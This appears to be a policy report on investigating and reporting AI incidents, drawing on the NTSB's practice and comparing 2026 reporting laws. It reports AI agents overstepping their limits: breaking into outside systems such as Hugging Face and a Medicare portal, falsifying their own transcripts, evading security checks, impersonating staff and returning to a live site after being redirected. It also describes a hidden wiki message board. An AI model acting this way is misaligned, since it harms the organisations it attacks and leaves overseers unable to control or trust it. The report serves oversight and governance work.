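The agency's main weakness is that it cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. It cannot write rules, impose fines or ground aircraft. It reports that recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. That is a good record for an agency that can only persuade, but the figure leaves out recommendations that are still open, so a regulator that takes ten years to decide does not lower it in the meantime.

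The NTSB does this work with a fairly small staff and budget. According to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), it had 416 employees at the end of September 2025, down from a high of 445 in fiscal year 2024. It requested $145 million for operations, roughly twice what METR raised in commitments over six months of 2026, plus a one-off $42 million to move its headquarters. Its staff work on more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year and help with about 450 foreign ones.

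### Letting the manufacturer help

The NTSB can handle so many cases with a staff of about 400 partly because of the party system, in which outside organisations take part in its investigations. The law makes the FAA a party to every aviation investigation, and the NTSB decides which others to admit, accepting only those that can contribute expertise. The parties' representatives report to the NTSB, and none may be in a legal or litigation role.

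The objection is that the organisations that know the most also have the most to lose from the findings. An aircraft manufacturer that may later face lawsuits helps to examine its own aircraft, and its engineers may steer a group away from an awkward line of inquiry without lying. The manufacturer also sees the evidence months before the victims' families, who cannot be parties. Cynthia Lebow and colleagues at RAND made much the same criticism in *Safety in the Skies*, which the NTSB commissioned in the late 1990s. They advised the board to make more use of experts from universities and government laboratories.

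Defenders of the party system reply that nobody else has the necessary knowledge. Few people outside the manufacturer understand a particular flight control computer well enough to say how it fails, and the NTSB could not employ such people for every type of aircraft. The NTSB can also punish parties that break the rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from its investigation of a panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight, after the company had discussed the case with reporters. A year later the NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and that the FAA's weak enforcement had contributed, even though both were parties to the investigation.

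The parties also check each other. Fear of Landing's *Mid-Air Collision over the Potomac* lists those who took part in the Washington investigation: the FAA, the Army, the airline, the makers of both aircraft and of the jet's engines, the unions of the controllers, pilots and cabin crew, and Canada's accident board. If the FAA's experts had tried to shift the blame onto the pilots, the pilots' union would have been there to object. These mutual checks are probably a better safeguard against bias than any rule about conduct, but they work only where several organisations with opposing interests take part.

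### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342 was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport from the south. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying down the Potomac River in the opposite direction, on a pilot's annual evaluation flight with night-vision goggles. The controller asked the jet's crew to switch to another runway, whose approach crossed the helicopter's route. The agency's chair reconstructs what happened next in her testimony to the Senate, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

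About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was "circling" to the other runway, but the crew didn't hear that word because of poor radio reception. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". Both times, the instructor pilot answered that he had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, on a route with a ceiling of 200 feet. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

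The helicopter crew said they could see the jet and then flew into it, but investigators also examined other possible explanations. They ruled out fatigue, illness, bad weather, mechanical faults and a shortage of controllers. The tower was below its target staffing that night but had enough people to give the helicopters their own controller. The supervisor had left that position combined with another, so one man was handling up to 12 aircraft, with 29 radio transmissions in the two minutes before the collision.

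In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the FAA's failures first. The FAA put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, did not regularly review the route, did not act on advice to reduce the danger, and relied too much on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. The statement then lists the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airplane, the overloaded tower team, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

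The FAA had plenty of warning. A jet had come within 200 feet of a helicopter near the airport, and a working group set up afterwards recommended moving or removing the route. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. In March 2025 the NTSB used existing data to count 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport were within one nautical mile of each other and less than 400 feet apart vertically.

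| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | The aircraft collide |
| 6 February 2025 | Salvage crews lift the helicopter from the river |
| 11 March 2025 | The NTSB issues two urgent recommendations |
| 30 July to 1 August 2025 | The NTSB holds a 33-hour public hearing |
| December 2025 | The Senate unanimously passes the ROTOR Act |
| 27 January 2026 | The board approves 74 findings and 50 recommendations |
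| February 2026 | The ROTOR Act fails in the House by one vote |
| April 2026 | The House passes its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10 |
| September 2026 | The NTSB rates 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable |
| 7 December 2026 | Congressional negotiators announce a compromise bill |

### The dispute over the recommendations

In March 2025, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations, asking the FAA to close part of the route whenever the conflicting runways were in use and to give helicopters another way through. The FAA had already restricted helicopters in the area, and it closed that stretch about six weeks after the collision, long before anyone had a full account of the causes.

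The 50 recommendations of January 2026 have progressed much more slowly. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) directs 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. Aircraft in busy airspace already have to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. The most disputed recommendation is that they also carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the aircraft around them. The NTSB calculated that ADS-B In would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

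The NTSB had been asking for about two decades for ADS-B In to be made compulsory. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* gives the main objection as the cost to owners of small aircraft. Homendy, the NTSB's chair, answered that portable receivers start at about $400, and that American Airlines had spent around $50,000 per aircraft to fit the system to its airliners. CBS News reported that the Pentagon endorsed the ROTOR Act, which would have imposed the requirement, but withdrew its support days before the House vote because of concerns about cost and security. The bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

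The House had its own bill, the ALERT Act. In February the NTSB (2026) told House leaders that the bill would leave many of the agency's recommendations undone. Committee leaders met with the agency over several weeks and rewrote the text, and in March the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) confirmed that the new version would address those recommendations. The NTSB's published list of recommendations gave everyone a standard for judging the bills.

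The FAA's head told Reuters in July that the agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. An FAA spokesperson told The Air Current that the agency had fully addressed seven recommendations and planned to have fully addressed more than half by the end of 2027. The NTSB was not satisfied, and Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reports that the FAA had still not said whether it would write a rule on ADS-B In. Ryan (2026), in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*, reports that in November the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of how much traffic the airport can handle.

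The December compromise would require military and civilian aircraft to use ADS-B In in crowded airspace, except on special high-security missions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) adds that routine military flights could no longer switch off ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's position. The Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that lawmakers expected to attach the bill to a year-end package and vote within days. Even if the bill passes, it will have taken almost two years, 67 deaths and persistent lobbying by the families to adopt a measure that US investigators had long recommended.

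### Crashes involving automated driving

The NTSB has investigated accidents in which software was driving. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove into the side of a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Investigators could read the car's data only with Tesla's help, because there was no standard recorder for such systems and only Tesla had the tools to decode the files. The NTSB asked the government to define what data automated vehicles must record and to make sure investigators could access it. It also asked six carmakers to restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for, and by early 2020 all of them except Tesla had replied.

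The party system also ran into problems after another fatal Autopilot crash, in California in March 2018. Tesla published information about the crash while it was a party to the investigation. The NTSB removed it, though Tesla said it had already decided to leave. The investigation continued, but punishing a company by removing it also hurts the investigator when only that company can read the data.

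That same month an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her, and with each change it disregarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. In 2019 the board nevertheless named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. This ranking matters because a reader who sees only the probable cause will think of a careless driver, although Uber had built a system that depended on a bored person staying alert for hours.

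### What carries over to AI

The same aircraft models fly for decades, so a recommendation that arrives two years after a crash still applies to most of the fleet. An AI model may be out of use before such a report is finished. OpenAI, for example, deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack within weeks. Findings about test environments, permissions and monitoring should stay useful for longer than findings about one model's behaviour. An AI investigator would also need to routinely issue urgent recommendations, like those the NTSB issued after six weeks in the Washington case.

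The evidence is different too. An aircraft carries recorders that its operator cannot easily edit, and the state takes custody of them after a crash. An AI company keeps its transcripts on its own servers and can choose which ones to hand over, and at OpenAI some agents had falsified parts of theirs. Investigators could partly remedy this by comparing a developer's transcripts with the logs of the organisation that was attacked. In the Washington case, investigators knew that the word "circling" had gone missing because they could compare the tower's recording with the helicopter's. AI investigators also have an advantage over aviation investigators, because they can rerun the incident, as Anthropic did, if the company keeps the model and gives them access.

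An airliner crash is obvious, but the victims of an AI agent may notice nothing, as happened in at least two of the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Somebody may have to find them and tell them. Aviation has a similar problem with near misses, which is one reason NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and controllers. The 15,214 close encounters near Washington were on record before the collision, but collecting them did not help until somebody was responsible for analysing them. An AI incident body would need people to analyse reports as well as a go team.

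The party system would be harder to copy. In Washington a dozen or so organisations with conflicting interests watched one another, whereas an AI incident may involve only one developer and a victim with little technical knowledge. An investigator could partly make up for this by admitting as parties the victim, the partner that built the test environment and researchers from a competing laboratory, although the developer would surely object to the competitor. The rule that parties check the facts and stay out of the analysis would be easier to copy. Under the NTSB's procedure, OpenAI would have had to put its view of the causes in a public file instead of commenting privately on the draft. The file would have to leave out some transcripts for security reasons.

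Subpoena power and the bar on using the board's reports in damages suits require legislation, and bills for an AI review board have proposed some version of the model. A law creating an investigator would not settle who acts on its recommendations. In aviation they go to a regulator with decades of rules and the staff to enforce them, and even there the NTSB found a third of the answers after the Washington accident unacceptable. The United States has no such regulator for AI, so an investigator would have to address many of its recommendations to developers, as the NTSB did with Boeing and the carmakers. It could also publish each recommendation, the developer's answer and its rating of that answer. A private organisation could start doing this without legislation.

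## Deciding which events are reported and investigated

An airline must tell the NTSB about an accident immediately, and a crash is hard to hide. AI developers had no duty as clear in 2026, and some of the organisations their agents broke into didn't notice. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that the public learned of that year's breakouts from independent researchers, AI companies, government evaluators and companies that the agents had hacked. California and the European Union already had reporting laws by then, so Kara concludes that those laws have important gaps.

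### What the laws require

The first of the American laws was the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which the act defines as those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

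- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them out without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

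A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

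Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it refers back to the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend it later.

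An outside responder would learn very little from these reports. According to the reporting section's text on the legal database Counsel Stack, the Office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Private bodies such as METR are not on that list, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office must produce a yearly summary, but the information in it will be anonymised and aggregated. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences a report will have.

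New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments aligned several definitions with California's. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the public will also be able to file them, as in California. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has opened registration for large developers and that the attorney general has set up an enforcement team.

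The state laws differ mainly in how quickly incidents must be reported. New York and Illinois, whose law also starts in 2027, allow 72 hours instead of 15 days but use essentially the same definition of an incident (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). New York also has a 24-hour limit for imminent danger, according to Wikipedia's entry on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

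The EU's AI Act has two sets of reporting duties, and both depend on the term "serious incident". Hennis (2026) explains in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that an incident meets the Act's definition if an AI system directly or indirectly led to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

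Article 55 already applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which OpenAI and others signed in 2025, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the outcome. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and requires reports to national authorities. It is not yet in operation because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules.

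The White House made the broadest demand. In October 2026 its Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose any incident with their models at once and to repair the damage quickly. The demand has no threshold. Hoefer recounts that the task force then held its first formal meeting and put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts. A developer that ignored the demand would still risk displeasing the government, which may be a strong incentive to comply for a company that wants federal contracts.

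| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | In force, not amended |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially California's | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Amended in March 2026; starts 1 January 2027 |
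| EU, Article 55 and code of practice | Serious incident with a powerful general-purpose model | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | In force |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | Postponed, for many systems to 2 December 2027 |
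| White House demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials | Announced in October 2026; no statute behind it |

### The thresholds and the events of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was the first big test of these definitions. California officials said it did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

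One could argue the opposite under the deception clause, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, many looked for ways past the company's security checks, and the benchmark tested hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI could have answered that the falsification was aimed at an automated scorer, and that agents looking for test answers did not demonstrate a greater risk of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator whose new bill would lower the threshold, considers it unclear whether any of the year's incidents was reportable.

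It was just as unclear in Europe whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Nobody died, and the attack did not obviously cause serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. The Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, as Fischer and Presta describe. The European response went further than California's because OpenAI reported the attack and the AI Office then had the power to ask for more information.

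The table applies both thresholds to this attack and seven other events. The entries in the last two columns are interpretations of the legal texts that no authority has ruled on, except for the Californian decision on Hugging Face and Hennis's view of the wiki case.

| Event | Who found it | Time to detection and notice | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face locked the agents out | Two days to the lockout; OpenAI's public disclosure eight days later | Below, say officials | Disputed; OpenAI notified the AI Office |
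| Claude model files 20 visa applications, May and August | Anthropic | Disclosed in October, about five months after the first filings | Below | Below |
| Claude model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Anthropic | About ten weeks to detect; police told in early October | Below | Below |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts outside its limits in a UK AI Security Institute test | The institute published the first report | Time to detection unclear; report on 4 August | Probably below | Probably below |
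| Agents tested by Trajectory Labs probe Epoch AI's website, October | Unclear | Neely gives no detection times; both organisations published on 13 November | Below | Below |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | A month from discovery to notice | Probably below | Probably below |
| Gemini hacks three companies in an outside lab's test | Unclear | Nearly two months before Google told the public | Probably below | Disputable |
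| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board | OpenAI knew before the press did | Public only after Reuters reported it; OpenAI had known for weeks | Below | Below, on Hennis's reading |

Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes how Trajectory Labs, a small evaluation company, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that did not exist. They looked for hidden parts of the site, tried to insert commands into its database and impersonated Epoch's staff by name and job title. Trajectory twice redirected them to a local copy of the site, but each time they recognised it as a copy and returned to the real one. Both organisations later published accounts, and Trajectory admitted that its oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave.

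None of the reporting duties in the table apply to Trajectory, because it did not train the models. California requires the developer to report an incident, but only after the developer discovers it. The same problem arises with the test at the UK AI Security Institute, where a government body ran the agents and Anthropic had built the model. Evaluators now run many of the most dangerous tests, so a responder should have agreements with them as well as with developers.

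The Philadelphia case shows a weakness in how the laws set reporting deadlines. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the tip and roughly another week or two to tell the police. If the event had been serious enough for California's law, the 15-day deadline would have started only in late September, when Anthropic found the tip, so the company could have met it despite the ten-week delay. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a developer no reason to search its records sooner. A responder could ask developers how often they search, what share of transcripts they cover, and how long their last ten incidents went undetected.

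Notification can also be slow for no technical reason. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached the Medicare portal before emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised, saying it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting until its own investigation was complete. Google told the public about Gemini's break-ins only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

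### Harm or near miss

Kara's first recommendation for GovAI is to extend mandatory reporting to near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise counts an event as an incident if it caused or could have caused real-world harm. It lists several uses for such reports, including spotting new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. All of these uses require reports of many more events than the few that end in disaster.

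The events at OpenAI in early summer are a good argument for near-miss reports. By the outage on 4 July, its agents had repeatedly broken the limits set for them, but no outsider had been harmed. A responder who heard about this on 5 July would have had two days to ask why the company was about to restart the tests. OpenAI might not have listened, and its own staff had most of the same information.

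"Could have" is hard to define, because nearly any mistake by an agent with internet access could conceivably have harmed someone. The federal guide's wording, a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk", is better but still leaves room for argument. A more practical test is to identify the safeguard that stopped the event. If one safeguard worked as planned, the company can log the event without reporting it. If the agent got through all but the last safeguard, or was stopped by luck, the company should report it.

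### Released or internal systems

Many of the 2026 incidents happened during tests, before or apart from any release to customers. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released. A reporting rule limited to products on the market would not have applied to that attack.

California's law does cover internal use, since a developer's report must state whether the event involved internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. GovAI asks lawmakers to go further and explicitly include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. When the damage stays within the test environment, developers can fairly object that breaking things is the purpose of a test. An attack on a sealed copy of a website, for example, shouldn't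 count as an incident. The objection is weak if the agent has reached somebody else's server.

### Fixed triggers or judgement

Fixed triggers are easier to enforce because both sides know in advance what counts, but the people who write them have to guess what will go wrong. California's legislators wrote SB 53 with the deaths of dozens of people in mind, but the incidents in its first year involved hacked companies and fictitious visa applicants. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that the law's purpose is to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. No breakout has clearly met the law's threshold, so the threshold will not generate much of that evidence.

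Agreeing on better definitions of reportable incidents could take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) draws a comparison with a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed the law, the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled.

Judgement has the opposite weakness, because the company usually does the judging. OpenAI had known about the wiki episode for weeks before Reuters revealed it in September, and had kept quiet while it dealt with Hugging Face. It then acknowledged that its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour in training, testing and use. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen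 SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended expanding incident reporting, but this is not yet law.

A responder can combine the two methods by listing a few facts that always require a report and letting anyone involved report anything else that worries them. People can then use their judgement to report additional events, but not to skip a required report.

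### The 24-hour proposal

Before the summer's incidents, Ortega (2025) proposed a more ambitious design in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Developers would notify a US government agency of an incident immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it. He modelled the design on the incident regimes that regulators already run in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms.

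Under his unusual trigger, any event that weakens a claim in the developer's "national security case" is an incident, even if nobody has come to harm. The developer would write this case before releasing a frontier system. It is a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat, and the developer must support each claim with evidence. One claim might be that the system cannot help a technically skilled person with no security background to find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. The developer would then have to report an incident if customers began using the system to break into companies, or if a researcher showed that they could.

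After the notice, the agency could coordinate emergency containment. It could examine the system and the developer's documents to find the cause, and then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

The trigger covers near misses without having to define them, and it adapts to each model. But the developer writes the claims, and a cautious lawyer would keep them few and vague. An agency would therefore need to approve the claims before release, and this approval matters more to Ortega's trigger than the 24-hour deadline. His proposal also covers only publicly released systems and extreme threats to national security, though he notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. Without that extension, the proposal would have missed the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and probably both of Anthropic's episodes with government forms.

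A 24-hour deadline is realistic for a first notice that gives the time, the systems involved, the victims known so far and a telephone number, but not for an explanation. The outside investigators at OpenAI could not reach confident conclusions even after their first two-day visit. If the law punishes mistakes in a first report, companies will wait until they are sure, as OpenAI did in Australia. California's provision for amended reports is a sensible way to address this, and GovAI recommends trialling safe harbours to encourage companies to be candid early.

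### Too many reports, and reports nobody makes

Broad triggers may produce more reports than responders can read. The first filter in Anthropic's wider scan marked 9.2 million transcripts as suspicious in one company's records alone. Every new trick for getting round a model's refusals might count under Ortega's trigger, because it might weaken some claim, and people publish such tricks constantly. A responder with a dozen staff cannot read all of this, and could miss a serious report among the trivial ones.

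Most reports should be quick to file and process. A company could send near misses in batches on a standard form, but report a break-in by telephone. Filing takes little work when the form has four questions, as in California. Searching transcripts, preserving data and finding causes take far more, and this work would burden a small evaluator like Trajectory much more than OpenAI. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, recommend shared infrastructure to reduce the burden of reporting, and warn that the RAISE Act gives some of those involved an incentive to avoid reporting.

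Their main objection is that all these regimes cover the wrong systems, or at least too few of them. A threshold based on the computing power used in training misses smaller models that are now efficient and act through agents. They propose criteria based on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can reach. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. When anyone can download a model's weights, the developer cannot see how people use the model and so has nothing to report.

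There is also a gap in reporting harm from ordinary products. Matias and Zhang mention the growing use of AI in health care and online child safety. A chatbot that gives slightly bad medical advice to a million people may do more harm than the visa episode, but no single event would alert anyone to it. Before California's law, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a hybrid system that combines mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones and with reports from the public and journalists. It found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

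GovAI's brief concentrates on frontier developers, and its recommendations would do little about these harms. That focus is reasonable for a law written after a summer of breakouts. An outside responder, however, can accept reports from victims, hospitals and people who run open models without waiting for a statute. It should say publicly which reports it will act on and which it will only store. Otherwise people will send it cases believing that someone is investigating them.

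### Which reports lead to an outside investigation

None of the laws in force requires an independent investigation. In California, the process ends when a state office reviews the report, and GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigator either. The brief recommends an independent investigation of every sufficiently serious incident or near miss. It also recommends that developers identify more reliably which agent did what and write plans to fix failures, that rules specify the data developers must keep, and that somebody check the results and share the lessons across the industry.

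A responder would have to decide what counts as "sufficiently serious". The NTSB handles cases in tiers, and its staff investigate far more of them than its board votes on. An AI responder could read every report, question the company about some of them and send investigators for a few.

Severity is a good first criterion, but an event can also deserve investigation because it is new, because it resembles events at other companies or because the company's explanation doesn't fit the facts. Anthropic's three break-ins in July would have qualified even without any damage, because OpenAI's agents had just done something similar. A responder should keep some capacity for such cases and publish its reasons when it declines to investigate a serious one.

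### A severity scale

The federal agencies leave severity scoring to each organisation. A responder that wants one scale for all the companies it deals with could start with the one below. It uses facts that people can usually establish within a day, and its deadlines come from existing laws and proposals. The deadlines run from when anyone at the company first suspects an incident, so a long internal investigation cannot postpone them.

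| Level | What has happened | Notice to the responder | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent crossed a limit, or only luck or the last safeguard stopped it, and the effects stayed inside the company's or tester's own systems | 15 days, in batches | The company investigates and sends a summary |
| 2 | An agent's actions reached outsiders who had not agreed to them, without a break-in or significant loss | 72 hours; the company tells those affected by the same deadline | The responder questions the company and checks a sample of transcripts |
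| 3 | An agent broke into an outside system or caused significant loss or disruption | 24 hours; the company tells those affected by the same deadline | Independent, unless the responder publishes its reasons for declining |
| 4 | Someone died or suffered serious injury, critical infrastructure failed, or nobody can stop the agents | Immediately | Containment first, then an independent investigation in every case |

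An event at level 1 or 2 moves up one level if the agent hid its actions from people, if the same failure came back after a fix, or if records are missing and nobody can establish what the agent did. The company sets the first score. The responder can later raise or lower it, but the company can only raise it. The responder can apply the same levels to harm from misuse or from an ordinary product, based on what the system did to people, though the deadlines will be harder to meet.

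On this scale, the visa applications, the Philadelphia tip and the wiki are at level 2. Hugging Face, the Medicare portal, the Gemini break-ins and Anthropic's four break-ins are at level 3. The UK institute's test is at least level 2 because it affected real people and organisations. The Epoch AI episode starts at level 2 and moves to level 3 because the agents twice returned to the live site after Trajectory had redirected them.

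Some of these scores are probably too high. Agents that fail to break into a website do less damage than agents that succeed, and an independent investigation of the Epoch episode might be a poor use of scarce staff because both organisations had already published their accounts. The rule about missing records may also penalise a small company more for poor bookkeeping than for what its agents did. If every such case brings in investigators, companies may start describing incidents in milder terms or searching their transcripts less.

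Scoring an event too low is more dangerous than scoring it too high, since nobody may look at it again. The Philadelphia tip is at level 2 partly because the site's records labelled it as spam. If a detective had believed it, the same behaviour might have reached level 3. OpenAI's first outage would have been at level 1, which allows 15 days for a report, but the attack on Hugging Face began a week after the outage. The message boards would have moved to level 2 once OpenAI noticed that they were back. Even if it had noticed on 8 July, the 72-hour deadline for a report would have fallen on 11 July, the day agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

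Early information also tends to understate an event. OpenAI's early sets of transcripts left out most of the relevant activity, and Anthropic counted three break-ins before it found a fourth. The responder should therefore score each event again after two weeks and at the end of any investigation. Every few months, it should also draw a random sample of level 1 reports, ask for the transcripts and score the events independently. If a tenth of the sample belongs at level 2 or above, the company's scores are too low, and the responder needs to read more of the company's reports in full.

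## Containing an incident and preserving evidence

Once somebody has reported an incident, the people handling it have to stop the damage without destroying the record of how it happened. Two documents from 2026 set out how to go about this. In their October guide, NIST, NSA and CISA sort ten voluntary practices into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and build technical controls; 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
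| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Test and secure the monitoring itself |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit and shut down the unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly |

The agencies expect developers to consult all ten throughout an incident, so the numbers are not a timetable. Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, does offer a timetable. It is one writer's early draft, posted in August with a request for criticism, and its four periods overlap:

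- **Hours 0 to 6:** The company secures its logs, notes the exact versions of the model and the test, and pauses access to the model if it can. It records what happened without yet explaining it.
- **Hours 6 to 24:** The company reaches a preliminary explanation, and an independent evaluator with secure access to the evidence challenges it.
- **Hours 24 to 48:** More experts assess how serious the event is and whether it could spread. Government officials decide whether to halt access to the model.
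- **Hours 48 to 72:** The company and officials tell the public what they can.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days, so under this timetable officials would have been deciding on a halt just as the attack was ending. The advice to save the logs in the first six hours is more practical, because doing so rarely slows anyone down.

### Confirming the event

Only the company can match suspicious activity to a particular agent, because it holds the transcripts. Its staff first need to know whether any agents are still running, what access they have and whose systems they have reached.

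Xiyue would instead first ask whether the model produced a new, working attack method, whether it evaded monitoring, and whether a user received information they could act on. These questions are better suited to incidents where a chatbot has given a stranger something dangerous than to those where an agent is running uncontrolled on somebody's network. Xiyue's list of less alarming explanations is useful in both cases. The model may have repeated something from its training data, its output may not work outside the test, or the logs may be wrong.

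Staff should therefore compare the transcript with a record that the agent could not edit. The agencies advise developers to route any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway. The gateway gives investigators a second record and the company one place to cut the connection.

An outsider can do more for the victim at this point than for the developer. A victim like Hugging Face cannot search developers' logs. A responder with a contact at every frontier developer could send all of them the times and network addresses of an attack and ask each to search its outgoing traffic. Developers would have to agree to this in advance and keep someone on call at night. Victims need to prepare too. SANS, which trains security staff, asks organisations whether their response plans cover a breach by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they would owe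 their own customers.

### Stopping it

The developer has to do most of the work of stopping an incident, and it has to set up the means to do so beforehand. The agencies recommend a written control policy that sets a response for each of several defined scenarios, with software that carries out the response automatically. Automation matters because an agent can take hundreds of actions while staff are still arranging a call. Johnson reports that the agencies also want "shut down policies" that govern when a model or test should go offline.

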